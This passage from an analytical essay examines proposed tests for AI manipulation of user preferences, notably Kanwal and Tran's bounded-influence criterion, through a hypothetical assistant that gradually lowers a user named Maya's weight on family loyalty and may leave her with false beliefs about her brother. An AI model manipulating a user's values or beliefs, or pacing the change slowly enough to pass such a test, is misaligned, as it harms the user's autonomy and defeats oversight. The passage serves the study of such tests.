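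Epistemic integrity is more useful. It requires that the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to become less accurate. Versions B and C both violate it if Maya ends up falsely believing that her brother exploits her. But it explicitly excludes moral disagreement. A variant of version C would pass if the assistant told Maya everything relevant about her brother and changed only how much she cares about family, because she would have no new factual errors.

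That leaves bounded influence, which compares a person's preferences with those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the gap between the two at time $t$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_\theta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t,$$

where $B$ limits the total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time.

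Suppose family loyalty has a weight of 0.8 in Maya's decisions, and would have stayed there if she had never talked to the assistant. In version C, the weight falls by 0.1 a week, to 0.2 after six weeks. The weekly gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 2.1. If $B$ is 1.5, version C fails in the sixth week.

Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.5, Maya would also exceed this limit in the sixth week, although her values were changing no faster than in the first. This may be an advantage in a test of manipulation, since someone could otherwise change a person's values completely and still pass the test by going slowly enough.

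Bounded influence does not depend on how the assistant caused the change. A fair and open discussion that reduced the weight Maya gives to loyalty by the same amount would also fail the test if the baseline were no conversation. Kanwal and Tran allow for other baselines, and suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

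For Maya, the baseline could be six weeks of talking to a thoughtful friend. The gap would then be small if the friend would have changed her values in much the same way. This baseline could allow honest changes while still excluding version C. But someone would first have to decide what counts as a fair influence on Maya, which an endorsement test was supposed to leave to her.
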